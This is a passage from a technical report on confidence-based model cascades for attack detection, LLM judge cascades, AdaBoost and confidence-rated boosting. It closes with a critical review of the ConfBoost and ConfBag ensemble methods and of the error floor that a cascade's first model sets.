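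The learned rules were more accurate than the threshold in all three problem settings. With the dog specialist, the advantage was clearest when the system passed on only a small share of images. There was little or no gain with two generalists or unchanged data. The researchers call the improvements significant but report them as curves instead of exact figures. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, see little improvement over the usual threshold in the same experiments.

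A learned rule can also be worse than a threshold. When the dog specialist trained on 8% of the other images, its strengths were harder to predict, and the small network fitted its training examples well but failed on new ones. The rule can learn which model to prefer only from inputs that exactly one model gets right, and these can be scarce. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, Model 0 alone made 295 errors, so the rule could learn when to prefer Model 1 from at most 295 sessions.

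### A later model trained only on difficult cases

In a TIGARS cascade, Model 1 is a specialist trained only on sessions Model 0 classified with low confidence. The threshold therefore sends Model 1 the kind of session it trained on, as long as the confidence bands used in training and at run time match. The dog experiment doesn't count against this design, because the dog specialist's subject had nothing to do with the first model's confidence.

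Even with matching bands, the gain may not rise as Model 0's confidence falls. Near a score of 0.5, many sessions may have features that fit both classes, so Model 1 can't separate them either. Sessions nearer the edges of the band may have patterns that Model 1 can learn. The gain could then be largest at scores around 0.2 or 0.8 and close to zero near 0.5. Outside the band, it could be negative because Model 1 was not trained on such sessions.

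Sessions with the same score can also differ in how much they benefit from a second model. Suppose that Model 0 is right 65% of the time on each of three kinds of session that all score 0.35. Model 1 might be right on 90% of the password-guessing attacks, after training on thousands of them, but on only 50% of the cross-site scripting attacks, after training on three. It might stay at 65% on failed connections with arbitrary labels. The threshold sends all three kinds to Model 1, although only the first benefits.

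The learned rule described above could not separate these sessions either. With 1,000 image classes, the first model's output shows whether an image looks like a dog, but with two classes it is a single score that determines the entropy, top probability and predicted class. The rule could learn which score ranges are worth passing on, but it would treat two sessions with the same score alike. To do better, it would also need the session's recorded features, which take little compute to process.

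The problem with wrong labels applies more directly, since mislabeled examples tend to collect in Model 1's training set. These examples can reduce p₁ on the demands that the threshold sends to another model.

In the ImageNet trial by Rosales and colleagues, no two-model cascade beat Model 0 alone. In the cascades that always used Model 1's answer on the images they passed on, Model 1 therefore did no better on average than Model 0 on those images.

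Developers can measure the gain before deploying a cascade. They run both models on held-out demands, group the demands by Model 0's score, and subtract Model 0's accuracy from Model 1's in each group. The band should cover only the groups where the difference exceeds c. Each group needs enough labeled demands for a reliable estimate.

### Agreement among small models

Another option is to replace the single first model with several. In *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024) accept an answer if a large enough share of the small models vote for it, and otherwise pass the input to larger models. The developer chooses the required share using a small set of new examples. No model needs further training, and the method works even when a commercial service returns answers without scores.

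Kolawole and colleagues call such a rule safe if the chance that the system accepts a wrong answer is at most a small number ε. The cascade's error rate is then at most ε above the large model's, because accepted errors add no more than ε and the large model can't make more errors on the inputs passed to it than it would on all inputs. Some sets of models have no safe rule. If the small models often make the same mistake, even requiring them all to agree isn't enough to make the rule safe.

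The cost depends on how much smaller the first models are. If k small models each cost a fraction γ of the large one and run one after another, the average cost relative to the large model is

kγ + the share of demands passed on.

If three small models each use one-fiftieth of the large model's computation and pass on 30% of demands, the average computation per demand is 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.36 times that of using the large model alone, a saving of 64%. If the three models are as large as the final one, the figure rises to 3.30 times. The method is therefore better suited to cascades that aim to save computation than to TIGARS, where the models are usually equal in size.

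On image and language tasks, agreement-based cascades were usually 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than single models with the same computing budget. They also did better than the confidence-based cascades from *Wisdom of Committees*. But this comparison assumed that the small models could run in parallel using no more of the computing budget than one would, which Kolawole and colleagues describe as an ideal case. Part of the gain comes from combining several models' answers, as in any ensemble.

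The savings were larger where a small model was much cheaper to use than a large one. In a simulation with small models on a user's device and a large one on a remote server, communication costs fell by a factor of 14 on a text task and 5 on ImageNet. The cost of renting processors fell by a factor of at least 3 on image tasks but by only 10% to 30% on language tasks. With commercial language models, the average price was 2 to 25 times lower than for other cascades of similar accuracy. The largest of these models cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.10 to $0.30 for the smallest.

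Agreement among the small models may give a better estimate of whether the first answer is right, but it provides no direct information about the next model. An input that divides the small models could be just as difficult for the large one. Kolawole and colleagues expect ensembles to help with specialists, wrong labels and changed data, but a split vote doesn't show whether asking the large model is worthwhile.

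### Predicting the larger model's confidence

Warren and Dras tried to estimate both sides of the best rule. They used two versions of the language model Llama 2 to answer multiple-choice questions, one with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and one with 70 billion. Their system has three parts.

The first part uses the small model's earlier layers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces the answer. The researchers also calculated the probability that earlier layers would give each option. An option that leads from an early layer onward may be more reliable than one that takes the lead only at the end, even if both finish with the same probability.

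The second part is a separate network with 86 million parameters, less than 1% of the small model's size. It reads the question and predicts how likely the large model is to answer correctly. To train it, the researchers ran the large model once on a set of questions, grouped its answers by entropy, and used each group's accuracy as the target.

The third part, a random forest, combines this information to estimate the chance that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. The system passes a question on if this estimate is above a threshold. The estimate leaves out cases where the large model would replace a right answer with a wrong one, so it isn't quite the gain used in the best rule.

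The table shows how many questions the system had to send to the second model to be more accurate than an ordinary top-probability threshold that sends 40% of them. The saving is in the total computing done by both models.

| Questions | Passed on by the new system | Saving in total computing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 15% | 42.5% |
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 31% | 15.9% |
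| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 31% | 14.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 30% | 17.8% |
| Common-sense questions (CSQA) | 34% | 10.1% |

The two sources of information helped on different tasks. On the exam questions, accuracy averaged over all deferral rates was 54.1% with the ordinary threshold, 54.4% with the small model's internal layers, and 55.4% with the large model's predicted confidence added. On the yes-or-no questions, the internal layers raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 78.9%, but adding the predicted confidence lowered it to 78.4%. Even the large model's actual confidence didn't help on those questions. Warren and Dras point out that guessing between two options is right half the time, which leaves a narrower range of confidence to work with. Two-class cascades like TIGARS may have the same problem.

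For small classifiers, a separate predictor may not be worth building. If Model 1 takes only milliseconds and processors are available, the developer can run both models on every demand and train a rule to choose between their answers. The cascade then no longer saves computing, but the developer doesn't have to predict how Model 1 would respond.

### Cascades of language models

Most recent studies of confidence-based deferral use language models. The second model is a more capable general-purpose system, usually much larger, that wasn't trained on the first model's difficult cases. These studies can show whether low confidence identifies inputs on which a better model helps, but not that a second model the same size as the first, trained on a small set of difficult cases, would also help.

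*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied a cascade that evaluates text written by AI systems. The first model is JEV, a commercial system that chooses from a fixed list of answers and gives each a probability. The second is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which costs about 277 times as much per judgment. In a typical task, the cascade decides which of two responses to a question is better.

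How well JEV's confidence separated right from wrong answers depended on the task. The AUROC was 0.88 on RewardBench, a set of mostly ordinary comparisons, and 0.73 on JudgeBench, where the judge often has to check mathematics, logic or code. On RM-Bench, it was 0.87 when the better response was more elaborately written, but 0.76 when the worse one was. For free prose without a reference text, the AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance, so no confidence threshold would be useful there. JEV was right on only 53.5% of these judgments, yet its average confidence was 0.91.

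Li and colleagues also ran both models on the same items, which directly tests whether GPT-6 helps more when JEV is less confident, as a threshold requires. On the 214 items for which JEV's confidence was below 0.6, JEV was right 55.1% of the time and GPT-6 69.6%, a gain of 14.5 points. On all 1,106 items below 0.9, the gain was about 7 points. On the 3,744 items at 0.9 or above, JEV was slightly more accurate, at 94.7% against 94.4%. GPT-6 also did worse on the items JEV was unsure of, but its accuracy fell less than JEV's, so the gain rose as JEV's confidence fell.

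The researchers then fixed a threshold of 0.9 and applied it to 1,610 new comparisons:

| Comparisons | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Passed on | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |

On RewardBench, the cascade was more accurate than either model alone because the two models made different errors and JEV made most of its errors when its confidence was low. On the harder JudgeBench, the cascade came close to GPT-6's accuracy but had to send it most of the comparisons. In a later live test on 570 comparisons from two new sources, the cascade and GPT-6 each got 90.2% right, compared with 76.1% for JEV alone. The cascade sent 74% of those comparisons to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

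Choosing the threshold requires some caution. Li and colleagues simulated developers who pick the cheapest threshold that appears to lose no more than two percentage points against GPT-6. The true loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of the trials. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced that share to about 5% with roughly 100 labeled comparisons. The live test used this stricter method, which gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

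A second study of JEV found much less benefit. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used JEV to grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, with several language models as possible second judges. JEV's confidence was only moderately informative on six of the seven sets graded on a scale, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.70, and no better than chance on the essays, at 0.49. With the cheaper second judges, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the threshold was chosen on the test data.

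The main reason was that the judges made the same mistakes. When Rao and Callison-Burch examined JEV's most confident errors on the scaled criteria, they found that the language models repeated 96% of them, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. A cascade can be more accurate than its second model only on inputs that the first model answers itself and gets right, but the second would have got wrong. With JEV first, no scaled set had more than 14 such judgments. On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 comparisons that JEV got wrong, and JEV was right on 9 of the 24 that GPT-6 got wrong.

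A larger second model can lower accuracy. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a small specialized model that was right on 92.7% of test questions, while the much larger Gemma 4 31B was right on 87.5%. One version of the small model was 94.1% accurate alone, but accuracy fell to 92.9% when Gemma answered the 10% of questions on which the small model was least confident, because Gemma was less accurate even on those questions.

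The best share to pass on also varies with the task. In the three-model cascade from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, accuracy on three kinds of unsupported statement peaked when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of items, then fell as it passed on more. On another kind, passing on items lowered accuracy at every share tested. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) explains this mathematically. Passing on more items could only reduce errors if the larger model were always right, but if it is wrong on 10% of all items, whatever their difficulty, passing on an item helps only when the smaller model's chance of error on that item is above 10%.

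Some small models give no usable confidence signal. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), right and wrong answers had the same average entropy, close to zero, so a threshold on entropy could not separate them. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of educational assessment, found that a cascade needs both informative confidence and a real difference in quality between the models. One small GPT model's confidence was informative but too low, so the cascade passed on 47% of decisions and lost much of the saving.

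Badly chosen thresholds can also waste good scores. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) studies systems that filter text by meaning, and compares the share of large-model runs that a cascade avoided with the share it could have avoided using the best thresholds. At a target of 0.95, seven combinations of system and task could have avoided less than half of the runs even with ideal thresholds. Another five could have avoided at least 80% but avoided less than half. One system used symmetric thresholds, and separate thresholds for the two classes might have avoided more runs.

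Developers can also use the second model to improve the first. In *From Deferral to Learning* (2025), a strong language model supplies strategies that a weaker one can apply to later questions, so the weaker model should defer less often. If Model 0 in a TIGARS cascade makes errors because its training data has too few examples of a pattern, adding more may be simpler than adding another model.

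## Comparison with standard boosting

Standard boosting focuses each new model on the examples that earlier models got wrong, however confident their predictions were, whereas a cascade focuses it on the examples with uncertain predictions. A cascade therefore leaves out the confident errors that boosting emphasizes when training the next model. ConfBoost combines the two designs, and Zoppi and Popov compared it with standard boosting on 23 datasets.

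### AdaBoost

*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) traces boosting to the theoretical question of whether a training method that produces models only slightly better than guessing can be used repeatedly to produce a model of any desired accuracy. Such a method is called a *weak learner*. A common example is the decision stump, a decision tree with a single test, such as whether a session lasted more than ten seconds. Schapire proved in 1989 that weak learners can be used this way, but his algorithm had practical drawbacks. In 1995, Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost, which overcame many of these drawbacks and became the standard method.

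Write the label y of each of m training examples as +1 for an attack and −1 for a clean session. AdaBoost then works as follows:

1. Give every example the weight 1/m.
2. Train a model h on the weighted examples.
3. Add up the weights of the examples that h misclassifies. The sum is the weighted error ε.
4. Set the model's voting weight to α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
5. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and the weight of each correctly classified example by e^−α. Then divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
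6. Return to step 2 until there are as many models as the developer wants.

At run time, every model hₜ votes +1 or −1, and the answer is the sign of f(x) = Σ αₜhₜ(x). The voting weight αₜ is 0.69 for a model with a weighted error of 0.2, 0.20 for one with an error of 0.4, and 0 for one that does no better than guessing.

After step 5, the misclassified examples hold half the total weight. The model just trained would therefore score 50% on the reweighted examples, so the next model has to learn something different to do better than guessing.

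Boosting can quickly reach zero training error with models that are each only slightly better than guessing. The share of training examples that the combined vote gets wrong is at most the product of 2√(ε(1 − ε)) over all the models, where ε is each model's weighted error. If every model has a weighted error of 0.4, each one multiplies this limit by about 0.98. After 339 models the limit is below 1 in 1,000, so the vote makes no errors on a training set of 1,000 examples. This limit applies only to the training data, but Schapire reports that the error on new data sometimes keeps falling long after the training error has reached zero.

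AdaBoost's weights depend on how confident the vote is as well as whether it is right. After any number of rounds, an example's weight is proportional to exp(−y·f(x)), where y·f(x) is positive if the vote so far is right, negative if it is wrong, and further from zero the more lopsided the vote is. An example that the vote gets right with y·f(x) = 3 has a relative weight of 0.05, one that it barely gets right with 0.2 has a weight of 0.82, and one that it gets badly wrong with −3 has a weight of 20. AdaBoost therefore continues to work on examples that are only narrowly right after it has eliminated the training errors. It differs from a confidence-based method mainly in that it gives the largest weights to examples on which the vote is most confidently wrong.

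### Boosting with confidence scores

In the original AdaBoost, each model outputs only a class. Schapire and Singer (1999), in *Improved Boosting Algorithms Using Confidence-rated Predictions*, which they first presented in 1998, let each model output any number. The sign of h(x) is the predicted class and its size is the confidence. The weight update becomes

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−α·y·h(x)),

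so a confident answer changes an example's weight more than a hesitant one does. The same number also counts in the final vote, where a hesitant model has little influence.

For decision trees, Schapire and Singer derive the best confidence from the training data. A tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and gives every example in a leaf the same output. If the attacks in a leaf have total weight W₊ and the clean sessions have total weight W₋, the leaf should output ½ ln(W₊/W₋). A leaf with 90% attacks by weight outputs 1.10, and one with 60% outputs 0.20.

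A model may also abstain by outputting 0, which is the closest standard boosting comes to deferral. Suppose a model is right on 50% of the examples by weight, wrong on 10%, and abstains on 40%. Its best voting weight is then ½ ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80. After the update, the examples it abstained on have 47% of the total weight, while those it got right and those it got wrong have 26% each. The next model therefore trains with more weight on the abstentions, but the weight on the errors increases much more.

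Bloomfield and colleagues cite this work as an earlier observation that a two-class score can indicate how difficult a demand is. But they use the score quite differently. In confidence-rated boosting, an error counts for more when confidence is high, whereas in a cascade a high-confidence error is not passed to later models.

### How a cascade differs

| | AdaBoost | TIGARS cascade |
|---|---|---|
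| What marks an example for the next model | a wrong answer | an uncertain score |
| Other examples | stay, with less weight | leave the training set |
| Who answers a demand | all models, by weighted vote | the first confident model |
| Model runs per demand | one for every model | one for most demands |
| Usual strength of each model | weak | strong enough to answer alone |

The last row follows from how the models answer. A decision stump that is right 60% of the time can be useful in a vote of several hundred models, because the others can outvote it. In a cascade, the same stump would give the final answer on every demand where its score was decisive. Model 0 in particular has to be good, because it answers most demands and no other model checks those answers.

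AdaBoost and a cascade can both protect easy sessions from a specialist's mistakes. A late AdaBoost model may do poorly on easy sessions because it trained mostly on odd ones, but many earlier models vote against it there. This protection depends on a large majority of the votes being sound. A cascade keeps easy sessions away from the specialist, relying on Model 0's confidence to identify them.

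### ConfBoost

ConfBoost has the cascade's signal and AdaBoost's structure. The developer chooses an existing classifier as the *base estimator*, such as a decision tree, along with the number of models k, a confidence threshold and a learning rate greater than 1. Zoppi and Popov then build the ensemble as follows:

1. Give each of the n training examples the weight 1/n.
2. Draw a sample of the training data, choosing examples with larger weights more often.
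3. Train a copy of the base estimator on the sample.
4. Run this model on the whole training set and record its confidence for every example.
5. If the confidence is below the threshold, multiply the example's weight by the learning rate. Otherwise, divide the weight by the learning rate.
6. Divide all the weights by their sum and return to step 2, until there are k models.

At run time, all k models score the demand, and ConfBoost averages their probabilities, or only those of the most confident models.

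Steps 4 to 6 never compare an answer with a label. The base estimator may need labels in step 3, but ConfBoost itself works equally well with an unsupervised detector, which learns what normal data looks like and measures how far a new example differs from it.

ConfBoost trains its models on progressively harder samples, but it is not a cascade because a confident prediction never ends the process early. A session that the first model scores at 0.99 still goes through all the others. Averaging only the most confident models doesn't save computation, since every model has to run before the system can compare their confidence.

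Under the original TIGARS rule, an example that leaves a cascade's training set never returns, whereas in ConfBoost it only becomes rarer. If a later model has trained on too few such examples and its confidence on them drops, their weights rise again. This lets ConfBoost correct the narrowing of its training data, similarly to the whole-data variant of Conf-Ensemble.

The right threshold depends heavily on the base estimator. *Spectral classification of OB-type stars using tree-based ensemble methods* (2026) compares several classifiers that sort hot stars into types. Two boosting methods had median confidences between 0.97 and 1.00, whereas a random forest had a median of about 0.75, although it was the most accurate of all the classifiers. Suppose a threshold of 0.9 marks 80% of one model's training examples as uncertain and 10% of another's. With a learning rate of 2, the uncertain examples'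 weights grow by a factor of 1.2 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Because the weights change so little in the first case, the next model trains on nearly the same mix of data as the first model did.

Zoppi and Popov ran into this problem when they considered combining different kinds of classifier in one ensemble. Each kind had its own distribution of scores, so a single threshold did not suit them all. They suggest calibrating the classifiers first.

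### ConfBag

Confidence Bagging (ConfBag), the same researchers' version of bagging, trains each model on a random subset of the examples and features, so one model might see half the sessions and 40 of their 80 measurements. Training does not use confidence. At run time, ConfBag combines the answers of either the models that are confident enough or a fixed share of the models, such as the most confident half, so different models can decide different inputs. ConfBag is useful mainly as a comparison, because it shows how much an ensemble can gain from using confidence only at run time.

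### One round on ten examples

Suppose a small decision tree sorts ten equally weighted training sessions into two leaves. One leaf holds six attacks and one clean session, so the tree labels all seven as attacks with a confidence of 0.86. The other holds two clean sessions and one attack, so the tree labels all three as clean with a confidence of 0.67. At a threshold of 0.8, the first seven predictions are confident and the other three are uncertain, and each group contains one error.

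In AdaBoost, misclassifying two of ten equally weighted sessions gives ε = 0.2 and e^α = 2. The weights of the two misclassified sessions rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and those of the other eight fall to 0.05. The weights then sum to 0.8, and dividing by this total gives each misclassified session a weight of 0.25.

ConfBoost with a learning rate of 2 doubles the weight of each of the three uncertain sessions to 0.2 and halves the weight of each of the seven confident ones to 0.05. Dividing by the total, 0.95, gives about 0.21 for each uncertain session and 0.05 for each confident one. The table also includes confidence-rated boosting, with leaf outputs from Schapire and Singer's formula, and a cascade that trains only on the uncertain sessions.

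| Session | Number | AdaBoost | Confidence-rated | ConfBoost | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, right | 2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Uncertain, wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Confident, right | 6 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Confident, wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0 |

The two methods differ most in how they weight sessions that the tree confidently got wrong. Confidence-rated boosting gives these sessions the most weight. ConfBoost gives them no more weight than sessions the tree confidently got right, because it doesn't use labels to set weights and so can't distinguish the two.

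If the same three sessions stayed uncertain, their share of the total weight in ConfBoost would rise from 30% to 63% after one round, 87% after two and 96% after three. Within a few rounds, reweighting can therefore have almost the same effect as excluding the other sessions. But the next model will have trained on more examples like these three, so it should usually become more confident about some of them, and their weights would then fall.

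### Wrong labels

Whether a confident error deserves more weight depends on its cause. If the session labeled clean among the attacks is a real exception, such as a backup program that sends traffic in bursts, the extra weight AdaBoost gives it is justified. If someone mislabeled an attack as clean, the tree's answer was correct, and AdaBoost gives a quarter of the next model's training weight to a labeling mistake. Each later model that correctly classifies the session as an attack will increase its weight again.

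AdaBoost's exponential weights make the effect of wrong labels worse. Schapire describes a variant with weights proportional to 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), which never exceeds 1. When the vote on a session is badly wrong, with y·f(x) = −3, AdaBoost gives that session 20 times the weight of one with a tied vote, while the variant gives it only 1.9 times the weight. A developer who expects wrong labels can therefore use the variant to limit their effect and still use labels as the signal.

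*Boosting Revisited* (Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in another family of boosting methods. Some of these methods concentrate on the examples with the worst vote. Earlier analysis suggests that they do less well than AdaBoost on noisy data because AdaBoost spreads its weights more evenly. How strongly a method concentrates on a few examples may matter as much as how it chooses them. In ConfBoost, a learning rate closer to 1 spreads the weights more evenly. The TIGARS rule has no such control because it either includes an example in the next training set or leaves it out.

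*Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) disputes the common view that AdaBoost handles noise badly. It argues that a model which fits every training example very locally confines the effect of a wrong label to its immediate neighborhood, and that averaging many such models shrinks the affected area further. On this account, the best protection against noise is to run AdaBoost with deep trees for many rounds, until the combined vote fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

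ConfBoost should cope better than AdaBoost with mislabeled sessions that look like ordinary attacks. As in a cascade, these tend to get confident scores, so ConfBoost will reduce their weight. It should cope worse with unusual mislabeled sessions that get middling scores, because it will raise their weight and that of their correctly labeled neighbors, whereas AdaBoost would raise the weight of only the sessions that the model got wrong. Zoppi and Popov did not add wrong labels to their data, so it's unclear which effect is larger in practice.

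### Accuracy on tabular data

Zoppi and Popov used 23 public datasets with up to about 200,000 rows each. Twelve, including CICIDS2017, contain network traffic, five cover hard-disk failures, and six contain errors or anomalies in industrial systems and connected devices. The 13 base estimators were eight supervised classifiers and five unsupervised detectors.

Since attacks and failures are rare in some of this data, the researchers mainly used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) instead of accuracy. For a two-class problem it is

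MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP is the number of detected attacks, TN the number of clean sessions classified as clean, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed attacks. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sessions are attacks. A program that labels every session clean is 95% accurate but detects nothing, and its MCC is 0 by convention. A program that detects 40 attacks and raises 10 false alarms is 98% accurate and has an MCC of 0.79. Detecting one more attack and raising one fewer false alarm would increase the MCC to 0.81.

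The table gives the average MCC over the 23 datasets for four base estimators, alone and in ensembles of 20 models. The first three are simple statistical classifiers.

| Base estimator | Alone | Bagging | AdaBoost | ConfBag | ConfBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.415 | 0.469 | 0.462 | 0.467 | 0.516 |
| Logistic regression | 0.281 | 0.308 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.425 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.447 | 0.443 | not run | 0.449 | 0.609 |
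| Decision tree | 0.747 | 0.791 | 0.769 | 0.804 | 0.803 |

With decision trees, ConfBoost outperformed AdaBoost by 0.034 and a single tree by 0.056. It reached 0.799 with only ten trees, slightly higher than a random forest (0.796) and the boosting program XGBoost (0.791), two popular tree ensembles that used 100 trees each.

ConfBoost also raised the average score of each of the five unsupervised detectors. The isolation forest's average rose from 0.25 to 0.32. This is a useful gain where no labels exist, but the detector still scores far below a single decision tree trained with labels.

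Strong base estimators gained very little from ConfBoost, which raised the random forest's score from 0.796 to 0.798 and XGBoost's from 0.791 to 0.798. In the example with 50 attacks, one more detection and one fewer false alarm together raise the score by about 0.02, ten times the random forest's gain.

The researchers also checked each dataset separately. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the MCC of the base estimator and of the better confidence ensemble, and counted a difference only if the intervals did not overlap. The ensembles were better in 222 of 285 comparisons and worse in 10, with no clear difference in the remaining 53. The total is 14 short of the 299 comparisons that 13 base estimators on 23 datasets would give.

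### Weaknesses of the comparison

Zoppi and Popov gave the ensembles many more chances to score well than the base estimators. They ran each base estimator with one combination of settings, nearly always the defaults, but tried 54 combinations for ConfBoost and 162 for ConfBag and reported the best result on each dataset. The figures for ensembles of 20 models appear to have been chosen the same way, since the best result for ConfBoost with decision trees over all ensemble sizes is only 0.002 higher than the figure for 20 models.

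ConfBoost's best result with 20 models was chosen from 18 groups of settings, which inflates the score. If all 18 were equally good, and chance shifted each measured MCC independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would exceed the true value by about 0.018 on average. The inflation is probably smaller, because results on the same dataset tend to shift together. But ConfBoost's lead over the random forest is only 0.007, and selection could account for all of it. The confidence intervals do not correct for this, because each is calculated as if the chosen result were the only one.

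The much larger gains for simple classifiers are more likely to be real. Linear discriminant analysis rose from 0.447 to 0.609 on average over 23 datasets, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. These classifiers draw simple boundaries between classes, and training several of them on different parts of the data lets the ensemble draw a more complicated one. Still, a developer who can use a decision tree would get better results from that alone.

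Zoppi and Popov tested ConfBoost with confidence thresholds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, but the 0.5 threshold has no effect in a two-class problem. With two classes, a supervised classifier's top probability is never below 0.5, so no example counts as uncertain. ConfBoost then divides every weight by the same number, and each model trains on a plain random sample. A third of the ConfBoost settings in the two-class comparison were therefore a form of bagging.

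Decision trees raise a similar doubt at the higher thresholds. By default, scikit-learn, the library used for most of the classifiers, grows a tree until each leaf contains only one class. Such a tree gives almost every example a score of 0 or 1. The main exceptions are examples with identical features but different labels, which no further split can separate. If the study used such trees, ConfBoost mostly increased the weights of examples that no classifier could get right, and treated the rest much as bagging does.

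The results fit this explanation. ConfBag, which ignores confidence in training, did as well as ConfBoost with trees, but ConfBoost was clearly better with the three simple classifiers, whose scores vary more. The two methods differed with trees in the study's separate test on unexpected inputs, however, so the reweighting must have had some effect.

AdaBoost was also at a disadvantage with these trees. Its theory assumes weak learners, but a full tree may classify its training data perfectly. The weighted error is then zero, and the next model has nothing to correct. If the only errors are on examples with contradictory labels, AdaBoost gives those examples half the total weight. This probably explains why plain bagging (0.791) did better than AdaBoost (0.769).

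Shallow trees would have been a more natural choice, and boosting often uses several hundred of them. Supporters of deep trees also recommend many rounds, so 20 models is few either way. Zoppi and Popov write that they used the same parameters for the standard ensembles as for their own. If this included the learning rate of 2, it would have doubled AdaBoost's voting weights and made its reweighting more extreme. In the ten-session example, a misclassified session would have had 16 times the weight of a correctly classified one, instead of 4 times.

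A fairer test would tune each method on data separate from the test set. In one such study, Akkerman and colleagues compared nine boosting methods on 20 two-class datasets, at several tree depths and with both simple votes and votes weighted by confidence. Six of the methods recalculate all the voting weights after each round, whereas AdaBoost sets each weight once. With shallow trees, these six methods could match or beat XGBoost while using far fewer trees. Methods other than ConfBoost can therefore also get good accuracy from a small ensemble.

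Zoppi and Popov addressed part of the problem in a second test. They added their methods to TALENT, a public benchmark that searches for settings automatically, and averaged the results over more than 100 datasets. Both confidence ensembles ranked far above single decision trees, logistic regression and naive Bayes. With random forests and XGBoost as base estimators, ConfBoost ranked about the same as those models alone or slightly higher, and trained faster. This supports the main pattern of large gains for simple classifiers and small gains for strong ones.

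The strongest competitors have also changed. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses RealTabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, neural networks that take in the training set and the new examples together and predict the new examples' classes in one pass. Both do very well without tuning, as does CatBoost, another boosting program. Zoppi and Popov did not compare ConfBoost with any of these three.

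### Training time and running cost

A single decision tree took 563 milliseconds to train on average, so training twenty on the full data would take about 11.3 seconds. ConfBoost with 20 trees took between 5 and slightly over 8 seconds because each tree trains on only part of the data, but that is still 9 to 14 times as long as training one tree. Developers can train ConfBag's models at the same time on several processors, but they have to train ConfBoost's one after another because each model's training sample depends on the previous model's confidence.

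Training happens once, but the models must run on every demand. The three-model cascade in the earlier example needed an average of 1.13 model runs per session, while ConfBoost with 20 models always needs 20. For 10,000 sessions, that is 11,300 runs for the cascade and 200,000 for ConfBoost. The difference may not matter for small trees, and 20 trees are fewer than the 100 in a typical random forest. With large neural networks, the extra runs would take too much computing for most systems. Zoppi and Popov left neural networks out of their main tests partly because such ensembles are so computationally demanding.

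The number of models can also understate how much computation an ensemble needs. If the base estimator is a forest of 100 trees, a ConfBoost ensemble of 20 forests runs 2,000 trees on every input. The average gain over one forest was 0.002.

### Replication

Zoppi and Popov have published ConfBoost and ConfBag as a Python package that can wrap any classifier that has the usual scikit-learn functions. The datasets are also public, and the scripts fix the random seeds so that others can reproduce the results exactly. No independent team appears to have published a replication as of December 2026.

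Neither test included a TIGARS cascade or Conf-Ensemble, so ConfBoost's lead over AdaBoost is weak evidence of how either would compare with AdaBoost. Older evidence for cascades is mixed, since Ferri and colleagues found delegating slightly less accurate than bagging and boosting. A replication could settle much of this by training a cascade, ConfBoost, plain bagging and a properly tuned AdaBoost on the same data, with the same number of model runs per demand for each.

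## Errors the cascade cannot correct

When Model 0 misclassifies a session with high confidence, the cascade does not pass that session to a later model. These errors limit how reliable a cascade can become, however good its later models are.

### The floor set by Model 0

Even with perfect later models, a cascade would still make all of Model 0's confident errors. Its probability of failure on demand therefore has a floor:

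P(failure) ≥ P(Model 0's score is outside the uncertain band and its answer is wrong).

In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, the floor was 45 errors, or 0.45%. The cascade made 155 errors in total, so better versions of Models 1 and 2 could remove at most 110. Model 1 made 35 of those 110 errors on the sessions it answered, so a developer who improves only Model 2 can't reduce the total below 80.

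Widening the band lowers the floor but sends more sessions to the later models. With invented figures, the example might continue like this:

| Sessions Model 0 passes on | Confident errors left | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 0.45% |
| 2,000 | 30 | 0.30% |
| 4,000 | 18 | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, Model 0 passes every input to Model 1, whose confident errors then set a new floor on the cascade's errors. How much a moderately wider band helps depends on the scores of the errors. Widening the band soon brings in an error at 0.92, but an error at 0.9999 stays outside any practical band.

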